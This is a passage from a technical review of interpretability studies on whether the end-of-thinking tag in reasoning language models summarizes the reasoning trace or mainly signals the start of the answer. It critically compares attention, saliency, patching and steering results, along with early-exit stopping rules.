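Li and colleagues' main figure shows one GSM8K problem. At layer 29, attention from the answer concentrates on the tag rather than the reasoning tokens. In the saliency plot for the same problem, the direct path from the trace to the answer is negligible, and the path through the tag dominates. Saliency is highest in layers 1 and 2, and the researchers place the main decisions in layers 5 to 15. Above layer 20, saliency fades on every path. They take this as confirmation that the information has finished moving into the tag, but saliency would fade in the same way if information had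 finished moving directly from the trace to the answer. The fading also makes the attention map at layer 29 less relevant, since little of importance happens there by their own measure.

The saliency result depends on how the researchers combined the connections. Their formula adds the saliency over a region, such as all connections between the answer and the trace, and multiplies the sum by a factor α that the paper doesn't define. If α turns the sum into an average, a long trace will look less important. For example, 400 trace tokens with a total saliency of 0.8 average 0.002 each, so a tag with a saliency of 0.1 would look 50 times as important as the trace, even though the trace's total is eight times as large.

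The appendix adds little evidence. It contains attention maps of more layers for one GSM8K problem in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, possibly the same one. In these maps, attention is spread evenly across the trace in early layers and shifts to the "boundary tokens" in deeper ones. If those tokens include the start-of-thinking tag, the shift can't be a sign of summarizing, because that tag comes before any reasoning. The appendix also describes other models and datasets as similar, but gives no averages or counts.

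The rest of the appendix argues that the bottleneck is universal and that words such as "Therefore" play the same role in models that have no tag. Li and colleagues call the tag a "Reasoning Attention Sink" and assume that sinks gather earlier context. But *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) concludes that sinks store surplus attention without contributing to the value computation. If the tag is a sink of this kind, heavy attention to it is evidence against the idea that it summarizes the earlier context.

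### Stopping when the tag rises in rank

Li and colleagues also built a stopping rule. At every token of the trace, they rank the whole vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next and check the position of the end-of-thinking tag. The tag typically falls below rank 10,000 as the reasoning starts, recovers to about 1,000, moves between 100 and 1,000 while the model works and rechecks, and finally climbs to the top. The program inserts the tag when

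rank of the tag ≤ t · exp(−λH)

Here t is the number of tokens so far, up to a cap; H is the entropy of the next-token prediction; and λ is 0.8. With an entropy of 1, the threshold is about 180 at token 400 and about 450 at token 1,000, whereas ThinkBrake waits until the tag is almost the most likely next token. Because SyncThink's threshold grows into the range where the tag's rank normally fluctuates, the method acts partly as a flexible length limit.

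For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rule averaged 62.00% accuracy with 656 tokens per question (671 in the detailed results), compared with 61.22% and 2,141 tokens for full traces. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for all three models tested. BBH is a collection of difficult symbolic and logical tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | GPQA | BBH | Average | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
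| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.1 | −2.1 | +8.1 | −2.8 | +0.8 | 69% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −0.3 | −3.6 | +3.5 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 55% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | −2.8 | +9.6 | −5.7 | +0.3 | 63% |

Every model loses accuracy on three of the four benchmarks and gains only on GPQA, where the full traces are a weak baseline. The Qwen-7B model scores 30.3% on GPQA with full traces and 32.8% with no reasoning, and the Llama model's 24.2% is about what guessing among four options would give. The Qwen-7B responses averaged 5,444 tokens with a limit of 8,192, so many traces probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. As with LYNX, some of the gain may come from making the model answer in time.

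The savings are real, but they aren't evidence for a bottleneck, because the rule uses the model's predictions at ordinary positions in the trace, before the tag exists. It would work equally well if the model later copied its answer from the text of the trace without attending to the tag.

### Heads that follow the trace

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that the thinking tags more likely separate the segments than store or summarize what came before, because both tags receive minimal attention from the answer. This Microsoft group, which is not the one that built the step-level probes, took 100 MATH-500 responses from each of three distilled R1 models (Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B) and averaged the attention of the answer tokens over all layers and heads. The answer tokens attended substantially to the trace, though less than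 to earlier answer tokens. The marker that opens the text acted as an attention sink. Responses to WildBench, a set of real user requests, gave similar results.

These averages contradict the claim that the answer barely attends to the reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the tag is unimportant, because the tag is one token and the trace can be thousands. In a model with 1,000 heads and a context of 2,000 tokens, if 20 heads gave the tag half of their attention and the rest gave it none, the tag's average share would be 1%. That would look minimal next to the trace's share, but it is 20 times what the tag would get if attention were spread evenly, and those 20 heads could carry a summary of the reasoning from the tag to the answer.

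In one example from the same study, averaging attention over all heads hid a possible source of an error. Asked to simplify an expression to the form Ar² + Br + C, the Qwen-1.5B model wrote "C is 0" in its trace and lost the constant term, −24. The average attention at that point falls mostly on nearby words, but one head in layer 16 attends strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0 and can be ignored. The model seems to have confused the constant with the cubic term, which is zero.

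That head is one of the *reasoning-focus heads*, Zhang and colleagues' term for the ten heads in each model that give the most attention from the answer to the trace. They lie mainly in the middle layers, from 8 to 16 in the Llama model and from 14 to 22 in Qwen-7B. For a few examples, the researchers plotted where one of these heads in each model directs its attention as the answer progresses. The attention usually begins at the start of the trace and moves forward, often stopping near a "wait" or "alternatively", where the first solution tends to end. Some plots have parallel paths that seem to follow a second solution or a check. A few heads in early layers also give the trace a lot of attention in total, but they spread it almost evenly, so the total mostly reflects the length of the trace.

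### Changing a conclusion in the trace

Since attention doesn't prove that the answer depends on what it attends to, Zhang and colleagues also used activation patching. They wrote pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether 5 or 6 is correct for the sides of a pentagon and for the sides of a hexagon. The model reasoned through both, and the researchers edited the texts so that the traces ended with the same phrase and had the same length. They then copied the hidden state of a token in that phrase from one run into the other and measured

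effect = (D − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

D is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other. D_clean is the value of D in the run that supplied the hidden state, and D_corrupted is its value in the run that received the hidden state, measured before the patch. An effect of 0 means the patch left D unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it moved D from D_corrupted to D_clean.

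In the pentagon example, patching the number in the trace's conclusion had an effect of up to about 0.5. If the model is equally confident in both runs, an effect of 0.5 leaves it undecided, though the researchers call the patch highly effective at flipping the answer. The pattern across layers is more informative. In the middle layers, patching the trace stops having an effect, and patching the last tokens before the answer's number starts to have one. The information therefore seems to reach the answer at about the depth where the reasoning-focus heads are. The result holds across 59 question pairs for the Llama model, 67 for Qwen-7B and 22 for Qwen-1.5B. The effect is larger when the trace and the answer both put the number in a box, perhaps because the model can then copy a repeated pattern.

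The test shows that the answer depends on the conclusion written in the trace, but it doesn't show how the information reaches the answer. Changing the number's state in an early layer also changes every later state that draws on it, including the tag's. The information could come directly from the number or pass through the tag.

### Reading moves forward with the answer

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, followed the forward movement in more detail. They studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, mainly on GSM8K, in layers past the middle of each model. For each answer token i, they calculate the average position of its attention in the trace:

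yᵢ = Σⱼ tⱼ · P(i, j)

The position tⱼ runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end, and P(i, j) is the share of token i's attention *within the trace* that goes to position j. If 80% of that attention goes to position 0.2 and 20% to position 0.9, the average position is 0.34. In correct solutions, this average moves forward as the answer progresses, while attention keeps returning to a few important places, such as the conditions of the problem, the plan and the conclusion. The forward movement appears in averages over 100 correct GSM8K solutions per model, and is less regular in 40 correct solutions on the harder MATH-500.

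Three annotators looked for this pattern in 200 solutions by the Llama model and agreed on all but three.

| Answer | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 159 | 12 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 23 |

In a balanced set of 100 solutions, the pattern appeared in 48 of 50 correct ones and 4 of 50 incorrect ones. The association is strong, though knowing which answers were right could have influenced the annotators. Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of internal certainty. A simpler explanation for the forward movement is that these models often work through the solution again after the tag, so each line of the answer attends to the matching line of the trace. When the trace is confused, there is no single line of working for the answer to follow.

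To test whether the reading pattern matters, the researchers selected solutions with good and bad patterns, computed the average difference between the two groups' hidden states, and added it to the model's hidden states. The best version raised the Llama model's GSM8K accuracy from 85.8% to 88.4%, but the same technique reached 87.5% without selecting solutions by reading pattern. When the researchers changed the hidden states only while the model wrote its answer, accuracy was 86.6%, a gain of about 11 problems out of 1,319. Changing the hidden states affects much more than attention, so this gain may not come from better reading.

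The study can't measure the tag's role because the shares P(i, j) cover only the trace. If an answer token gave 99% of its attention to the tag and 1% to the trace, the calculation would rescale that 1% to 100%, and the same forward path could still appear.

One of its failures does bear on the question. In a problem about numbered cubes, the Llama model goes back and forth between 22 and 35 and ends its trace on 35, the correct answer. After the tag, it returns to its earlier reading of the problem and gets the answer wrong. If the tag held a clear summary of the conclusion and the answer relied on it, the model should have answered 35. The researchers describe such cases as rare, and one case can't rule out a summary in ordinary traces.

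### What the tag itself attends to

Information can flow from the trace into the tag's hidden state when the tag attends to the trace, and from there to the answer when the answer attends to the tag. In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the tag in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attends most to passages that begin a line of reasoning or state an important conclusion.

They used this to remove unhelpful reasoning while the model is still thinking. Every 100 or 200 tokens, the program inserts a short text telling the model that time is up and that it should summarize in one sentence, followed by the end-of-thinking tag. It then scores each reasoning step r by the average attention from the tag to the step's tokens:

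score(r) = average of a(tag, j) over all heads and all tokens j in r

The program deletes the lowest-scoring tokens from the memory that later tokens can attend to, starting with those in the lowest-scoring steps. It then removes the inserted text and tag, and the model continues.

Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 52.6% to 55.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For the Qwen model, about 94% of the gain comes from three small competitions:

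| Benchmark | Problems | Full memory | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 75.0% | 82.5% |

The improvement on these three is ten problems out of 100. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, accuracy rose by 0.2 points. On AIME 2025, deleting tokens at random solved three more problems than keeping the full memory, while deleting them by the tag's scores solved four more. Random deletion gave no gain on AIME 2024. Attention from the tag may well pick out useful steps, but these results are too noisy to show it reliably.

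Choi and colleagues report that the tag gives inaccurate scores without the request for a summary, but their evidence is mixed. In a simpler version that ignores step boundaries, adding the request raised AMC accuracy from 70.0% to 77.5% but lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 40.0% to 36.7%. If the request matters, a natural tag may attend to different tokens than a tag used with the request.

The method also doesn't rely on the tag to store information, because the program discards the tag each time and keeps the selected parts of the trace. Keeping the tag and deleting the trace would come closer to testing whether the tag is sufficient.

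A figure in *FROST* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of attention between the tag and the trace, for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning model on one GSM8K problem. In deep layers, a few sentences receive most of the attention weight. However, the paper labels the end-of-thinking tag as the final answer token. If the weights belong to the tag, the figure shows which sentences the tag attends to, and the answer may attend to different ones.

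### Which differences explain the disagreement

Different models or tasks can't explain the conflict between SyncThink and the studies in which the answer attends to the trace. Li et al. and Zhang et al. both used distilled R1 models built on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B. Chen et al. found forward reading on GSM8K, the same dataset the bottleneck example comes from.

Layer depth explains more of the difference between the two attention maps. The Llama model could attend to the trace in its middle layers and then mostly to the tag near the top, where it has little left to retrieve. Both maps would then be correct, and the tag would be acting as an attention sink at layer 29. Measuring the tag's value vectors could test this, but Li and colleagues don't report them.

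The choice of answer tokens may also matter. In the train example, the model might attend to the trace while it restates the times and the subtraction, and use the tag only when it writes "95". Attention averaged over the whole answer would then mostly reflect the restating. The patching test focuses on the token that decides the answer, but it doesn't show whether the information passed through the tag.

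The saliency result is harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues report negligible direct flow from the trace to the answer and place the main decisions in layers 5 to 15, almost the same layers in which Zhang and colleagues find the Llama model's reasoning-focus heads. An unexplained averaging step could account for the difference. If it doesn't, one of the two papers is wrong about these layers, and Li and colleagues' single example is much weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues' 100 responses from each of three models. Information very probably flows directly from the trace to the answer, though some may also come from the tag.

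Koh and colleagues found that raising attention to an inserted tag makes models less likely to continue reasoning after it, so the tag may mainly signal that it is time to answer rather than provide a summary of the reasoning.

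## Interventions on the tag and on single hidden states

Probes and attention maps leave the model unchanged, so they can't show what an answer depends on. Testing whether the answer depends on the tag's hidden state, or could come from that state alone, requires an intervention. Researchers have come close to such tests by changing how much the answer attends to an inserted tag, and by copying single hidden states from a written-out solution into a run without one.

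### Reasoning that continues after the tag

Koh and colleagues used DEER and Dynasor, two of the rules that rely on trial answers, to stop four models early across five benchmarks. The models often kept reasoning after the inserted tag, wrote a second tag and only then gave a proper answer. The researchers call this *spurious termination*. The table shows averages over the benchmarks, and savings are relative to full traces.

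| Model | Rule | Second tag | Thinking tokens saved | All tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DEER | 2.2% | 26% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Dynasor | 2.5% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.3% | 32% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | Dynasor | 2.8% | 64% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DEER | 16.3% | 22% | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Dynasor | 28.4% | 45% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9% | 44% | 9% |
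| QwQ-32B | Dynasor | 22.8% | 57% | 25% |

For QwQ-32B, DEER removes 44% of the thinking tokens but only 9% of all tokens, because the model does much of its reasoning after the end-of-thinking tag instead. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the stopped runs were allowed longer answers than the full runs. Still, counting only thinking tokens can badly overstate the savings from early exit.

The text before the second tag looks like ordinary reasoning. In the eight AIME problems where R1-Distill-14B wrote a second tag under DEER, it produced a median of 4,674 tokens before that tag, with 22 uses of "Wait", and 463 tokens after it, with none. Across 168 such traces from the five benchmarks, the continuation tended to be longer when the early exit had removed more reasoning (correlation 0.67). The low rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model may be too low, because 29 of its answers under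 DEER contained "Wait" and 20 of those hit the length limit before a second tag could have appeared.

When a model wrote its own tag, it never produced a second one in any setting. The difference from inserted tags must lie in the text before the tag, because hidden states depend on the text and not on who wrote it. In R1-Distill-14B's MATH traces, second tags were rare when DEER removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of cases when it removed more than nine tenths.

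Complete traces also tend to end with a boxed answer. On MATH, 78% of R1-Distill-14B's complete traces have one within five characters of the tag. Where the model kept reasoning after DEER's inserted tag, none of the cut traces contained a boxed answer, but 93% of the second tags came right after one. Models also differ in how often they write a second tag. Given an empty trace, QwQ-32B wrote one in 60% of cases and R1-Distill-14B in none.

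These findings make it risky to treat hidden states at inserted tags as equivalent to those at natural tags. A probe trained at natural tags on MATH learns mostly from states that follow a boxed answer, so its scores at inserted tags may be unreliable. If the model reasons for thousands more tokens after the tag, the correctness of its eventual answer is also a poor label for what its state at the tag contained. Adding a phrase such as "Final answer:" after the tag avoids most of this problem, which may be why entropy after the tag tracked accuracy in the distilled R1 models only when Wang and colleagues added such a phrase.

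Models also resume reasoning more often when their trial answer is wrong. On MATH, QwQ-32B wrote a second tag 77% of the time when its trial answer at the exit was wrong, and the overall rate implies about 35% when it was right. Harder problems could account for part of this difference, but it still counts against the idea that reasoning models encode correctness without using it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds evidence against that idea from an experiment that changed hidden states along a direction associated with confidence. In one chemistry problem, Qwen3-32B normally settles on option D and closes its trace, but it goes back over the other options when the confidence direction is turned down. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the model may use something like confidence to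 decide when to stop.

### Turning up attention to the tag

Koh and colleagues suspected that models keep reasoning because the tokens after an inserted tag attend to it too little. To test this, they added a constant α to the tag's attention score for every answer token i, in every layer and head:

s′(i, tag) = s(i, tag) + α

An attention weight w then becomes

w′ = w·e^α / (1 − w + w·e^α)

With α = 1, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.0544/1.0344, or about 0.053. The main experiments used α = 2 and α = 4, which raise the same weight to 0.13 and 0.53. At α = 4, the share left for everything else, including the trace, falls from 0.98 to 0.47.

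The table compares this with simpler changes applied to the same R1-Distill-14B traces that DEER had stopped. The figures are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Change | Second tag | Answer length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 1,252 | 73.3% |
| More attention to the tag (α = 4) | 3.8% | 667 | 75.1% |
| Less attention to the tag (α = −4) | 13.3% | 1,658 | 71.2% |
| An extra tag after the inserted one | 4.4% | 761 | 73.3% |
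| A sentence before the tag announcing the final answer | 0.1% | 444 | 74.6% |
| No tags allowed in the answer | 0.0% | 2,189 | 69.4% |

More attention to the tag makes the model much more likely to move on to its answer. Less attention makes second tags slightly rarer on average but answers longer, so its effect isn't simply the reverse. Forbidding further tags prevents the repeated tags but not the underlying behavior, and it produces the longest answers. The announcing sentence works better than the attention change and requires no access to the model's internals. The tag therefore seems to be one of several cues that the reasoning is over, and the wording around it can have the same effect.

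To check that the effect was specific to the tag, the researchers applied the same constant at three other positions: the start-of-thinking tag, the token just before the inserted tag and the token ten places before it. On MATH and GPQA, applying it at the start-of-thinking tag or the more distant token did not clearly reduce continued reasoning, and applying it at the token just before the tag, typically a formatting token, increased continued reasoning. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. Drawing attention away from the trace is therefore not enough to make the model stop, although the same constant diverts more attention at a position that already has a high weight.

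The effect is weaker in other models. For QwQ-32B under DEER, α = 2 lowers the rate of second tags from 33.9% to 28.0%, and accuracy drops from 83.2% to 81.1%. At α = 8, generation becomes unstable in the two distilled models tested at that strength.

The averages also obscure a drawback. This table gives accuracy at α = 0 and α = 4 separately for the R1-Distill-14B traces that originally led to a second tag and for the rest.

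| Benchmark | Traces with a second tag | α = 0 | α = 4 | Other traces | α = 0 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 99 | 91.9% | 79.8% | 401 | 86.3% | 89.5% |
| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1% | 68.2% | 1,275 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| GPQA | 18 | 77.8% | 72.2% | 180 | 50.6% | 52.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 9 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 31 | 80.6% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 22 | 50.0% | 54.5% |

On MATH, the model loses 12 correct answers among the affected traces and gains 13 among the others. Koh and colleagues attribute the loss to exits that came too early. The model had been making up for what the exit removed by continuing to reason, and stronger attention to the tag suppressed that reasoning. Weaker attention to the trace could also have done harm, but accuracy rose on the other traces, which received the same treatment. If the tag contained a better conclusion than the model could reach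 from the partial trace, more attention to it should have helped the affected traces. The results are more consistent with the tag being a signal to start answering than a store of reasoning.

### Hiding the tag from the answer

Koh and colleagues also tried values of α as low as −256, which reduces the tag's attention weight to almost zero. This comes close to testing whether the answer uses the tag. They ran this test on R1-Distill-14B with DEER, for AMC, GPQA and MATH, and on R1-Distill-1.5B with both stopping rules. Large negative values left accuracy mostly intact but made second tags much more frequent and answers much longer.

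So a model can usually answer correctly without attending directly to the inserted tag. This counts against Li and colleagues' claim that the tag is a bottleneck through which the answer gets its information. However, the answers were longer, so the model may have worked out again whatever it could no longer get from the tag.

Information from the tag may also have reached the answer indirectly. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this problem for models that answer questions about images. When researchers block the answer token from attending to the question, tokens between the two can still attend to the question and pass its content to the answer token. Koh and colleagues appear to have left a similar path open. They inserted a blank line after the tag, and their software applied the constant only once the model began generating. The blank line could therefore attend to the tag as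 usual, and the answer could attend to the blank line.

The experiment also covers only inserted tags. A natural tag follows finished reasoning and may contain more that is worth using.

### Copying one hidden state into a direct answer

The patching test by Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft changed a conclusion but left the rest of the trace visible. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, came closer to testing sufficiency by removing the whole written solution. They used two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K.

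Each model first solved a problem step by step, and the researchers saved its hidden states. They then gave it the same problem and told it to answer with only a number. At the last token of this new prompt, they replaced the hidden state in one layer with a saved state from the same layer and let the model continue. For the train question, they might copy the state at "minutes" or at "95" from the worked solution. They repeated this for every token of the solution and about half the layers.

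Llama solves 84.6% of the problems with written steps and 8.7% without them. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied state led to the correct answer. Qwen's figures are 89.2%, 19.8% and 99.7%. The 99.5% and 99.7% include problems that the model got wrong in its written solution.

Those near-perfect figures depend on a large number of attempts. A typical Llama solution has about 180 tokens, which gives nearly 3,000 patches over 16 layers, and a problem counts as solved if any one of them works. As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. The random vectors still worked in 20.7% of cases, an average of about 135 successes per problem, so they might also solve a large share of problems. But the drop from 100% to 20.7% shows that the content of the copied state usually matters.

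The success rate of individual patches is more informative, and it declines from the first quarter of the solution to the last. The two right-hand columns are for Llama only.

| Source of the copied state | Success, Llama | Success, Qwen | Outputs with full written reasoning | Success when the output is only an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 33.6% | 36.0% | 21.9% | 9.1% |
| Second quarter | 25.0% | 28.3% | 14.2% | 8.4% |
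| Third quarter | 24.9% | 27.4% | 13.9% | 8.8% |
| Last quarter | 22.0% | 23.2% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that information for solving the task is concentrated in the earlier tokens. But early states may help mainly by making the model ignore the instruction to answer at once. The model can still read the question, and its outputs with full reasoning are right 62.5% of the time. When it gives only an answer, patching in early states does no better than the 8.7% accuracy it gets without a patch. Patching in states from the last quarter of the solution gives 15.3%, so the answer is easier to recover from late states, though most attempts still fail.

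The test of output length fits this explanation. When the model was allowed longer outputs, copying the state from a single well-chosen place in the first quarter solved 71% to 80% of problems, depending on the limit. No single place in the other quarters solved more than 24%. A state from the start of a solution can hardly contain the result of a calculation the model hasn't done yet. With fewer than 25 tokens available, the last quarter did best, but only when the researchers combined successes from at least 50 places.

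Information from the solution also seems to be spread over many parts of the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copied the outputs of attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B from worked solutions to simple word problems into runs without written reasoning, just after the words "The answer is". Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but copying a set of heads together moved the model's predictions toward those it makes after reasoning. Random activations did not have this effect. Activations from a different problem had a weaker but still noticeable effect, so some of what the heads carry is a general way of answering rather than the solution to a particular problem.

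### Directions chosen with the correct answer

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a November 2026 follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas, extends the patching to 25 tasks. For each question, the researchers copied states from the written solution into the direct-answer run and sorted them by whether the model then answered correctly. They averaged the successful states (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻) and combined them into a direction:

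d = c⁺ − 0.5·c⁻

They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length, and let the model answer.

| Condition | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written steps | 69% | 77% |
| The question's own direction d | 85% | 86% |
| Average of the failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Average direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

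The models wrote about 19 tokens per answer with the question's own direction, compared with roughly 200 to 250 when they wrote out their steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that a written chain is not the shortest way to reach the answer.

However, building d requires the correct answer. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". The successful states are then the ones that make the model say "yes", so their average will push it toward "yes" whether or not it had worked anything out. This would also explain the very low accuracy with the failed states. It predicts that averaging over a task will achieve little, because directions toward "yes" and "no" largely cancel out. Building directions toward a chosen wrong answer in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from steering the model toward an answer. On arithmetic problems, steering probably doesn't explain the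 whole gain, since the models write out short calculations. Llama, for example, uses 39 tokens per GSM8K problem instead of 179.

The method can't yet replace the written solution. When the researchers trained a predictor to find the direction from the prompt alone, accuracy was no higher than with direct answers.

All three patching studies used ordinary language models prompted to show their steps. These models have no end-of-thinking tag, so the results are only indirect evidence about the tag. They show that patching a single hidden state can change how a model answers, but that getting the finished answer from one late state is difficult.

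### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have overwritten the hidden states of a natural end-of-thinking tag in a reasoning model, or made the model answer from those states alone. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) comes close by tracing what individual attention heads contribute at the tokens around the closing tag, but it studies refusals of harmful requests, not the correctness of answers.

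Results from other settings make it plausible that the tag holds a summary. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in short logic problems, the states that most affect the answer are at tokens that close or anchor each block of the problem. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers corrupted the tokens of an answer in Gemma 3 27B, then restored the original state only at the line break after the answer. This partly restored the model's stated confidence, so a formatting token can hold information that the model later uses.

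Training can also make special tokens stand in for reasoning. *AbridgeKV* (2026) trains a model to compress each block of 512 tokens into a few special positions, then deletes the block from memory, so the model can use only the compressed version when it generates later text. Ordinary reasoning models don't need to compress their reasoning this way, because the whole trace remains available when they answer.

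An experiment on natural tags could use pairs of similar questions. In the train example, one trace ends with 95 minutes, and a second trace, for a train that arrives at 11:25, ends with 105. The table shows the expected answer for the first train under each explanation. "Fails" means that the model does no better than when both the tag and the trace are hidden.

| Change | The answer relies on the tag | The answer relies on the trace | Either is enough |
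|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tag, keep the trace | fails | 95 | 95 |
| Hide the trace, keep the tag | 95 | fails | 95 |
| Keep the trace, replace the tag's states with the second train's | 105 | 95 | 95 or 105 |

Real test questions would have to be harder, because a model could solve this one from the question alone. To hide the trace, researchers would have to block attention to it from every position after the tag, including the blank line. To replace the tag's content, they would have to overwrite its states in every layer. If they changed only one layer, the tag would attend to the original trace again in the layers above.

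The experiment would also need comparison positions. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) overwrites the states of a written solution with states from a run without one, then does the same at an equal number of random positions elsewhere. The most useful comparisons for the tag would be the last token of the reasoning and an ordinary blank line.

Traces that don't state their answer just before the tag would again be the most informative. GPQA might be a source of them, since only 9% of R1-Distill-14B's full traces on GPQA have a boxed answer right before the tag, although others may state the answer in words.
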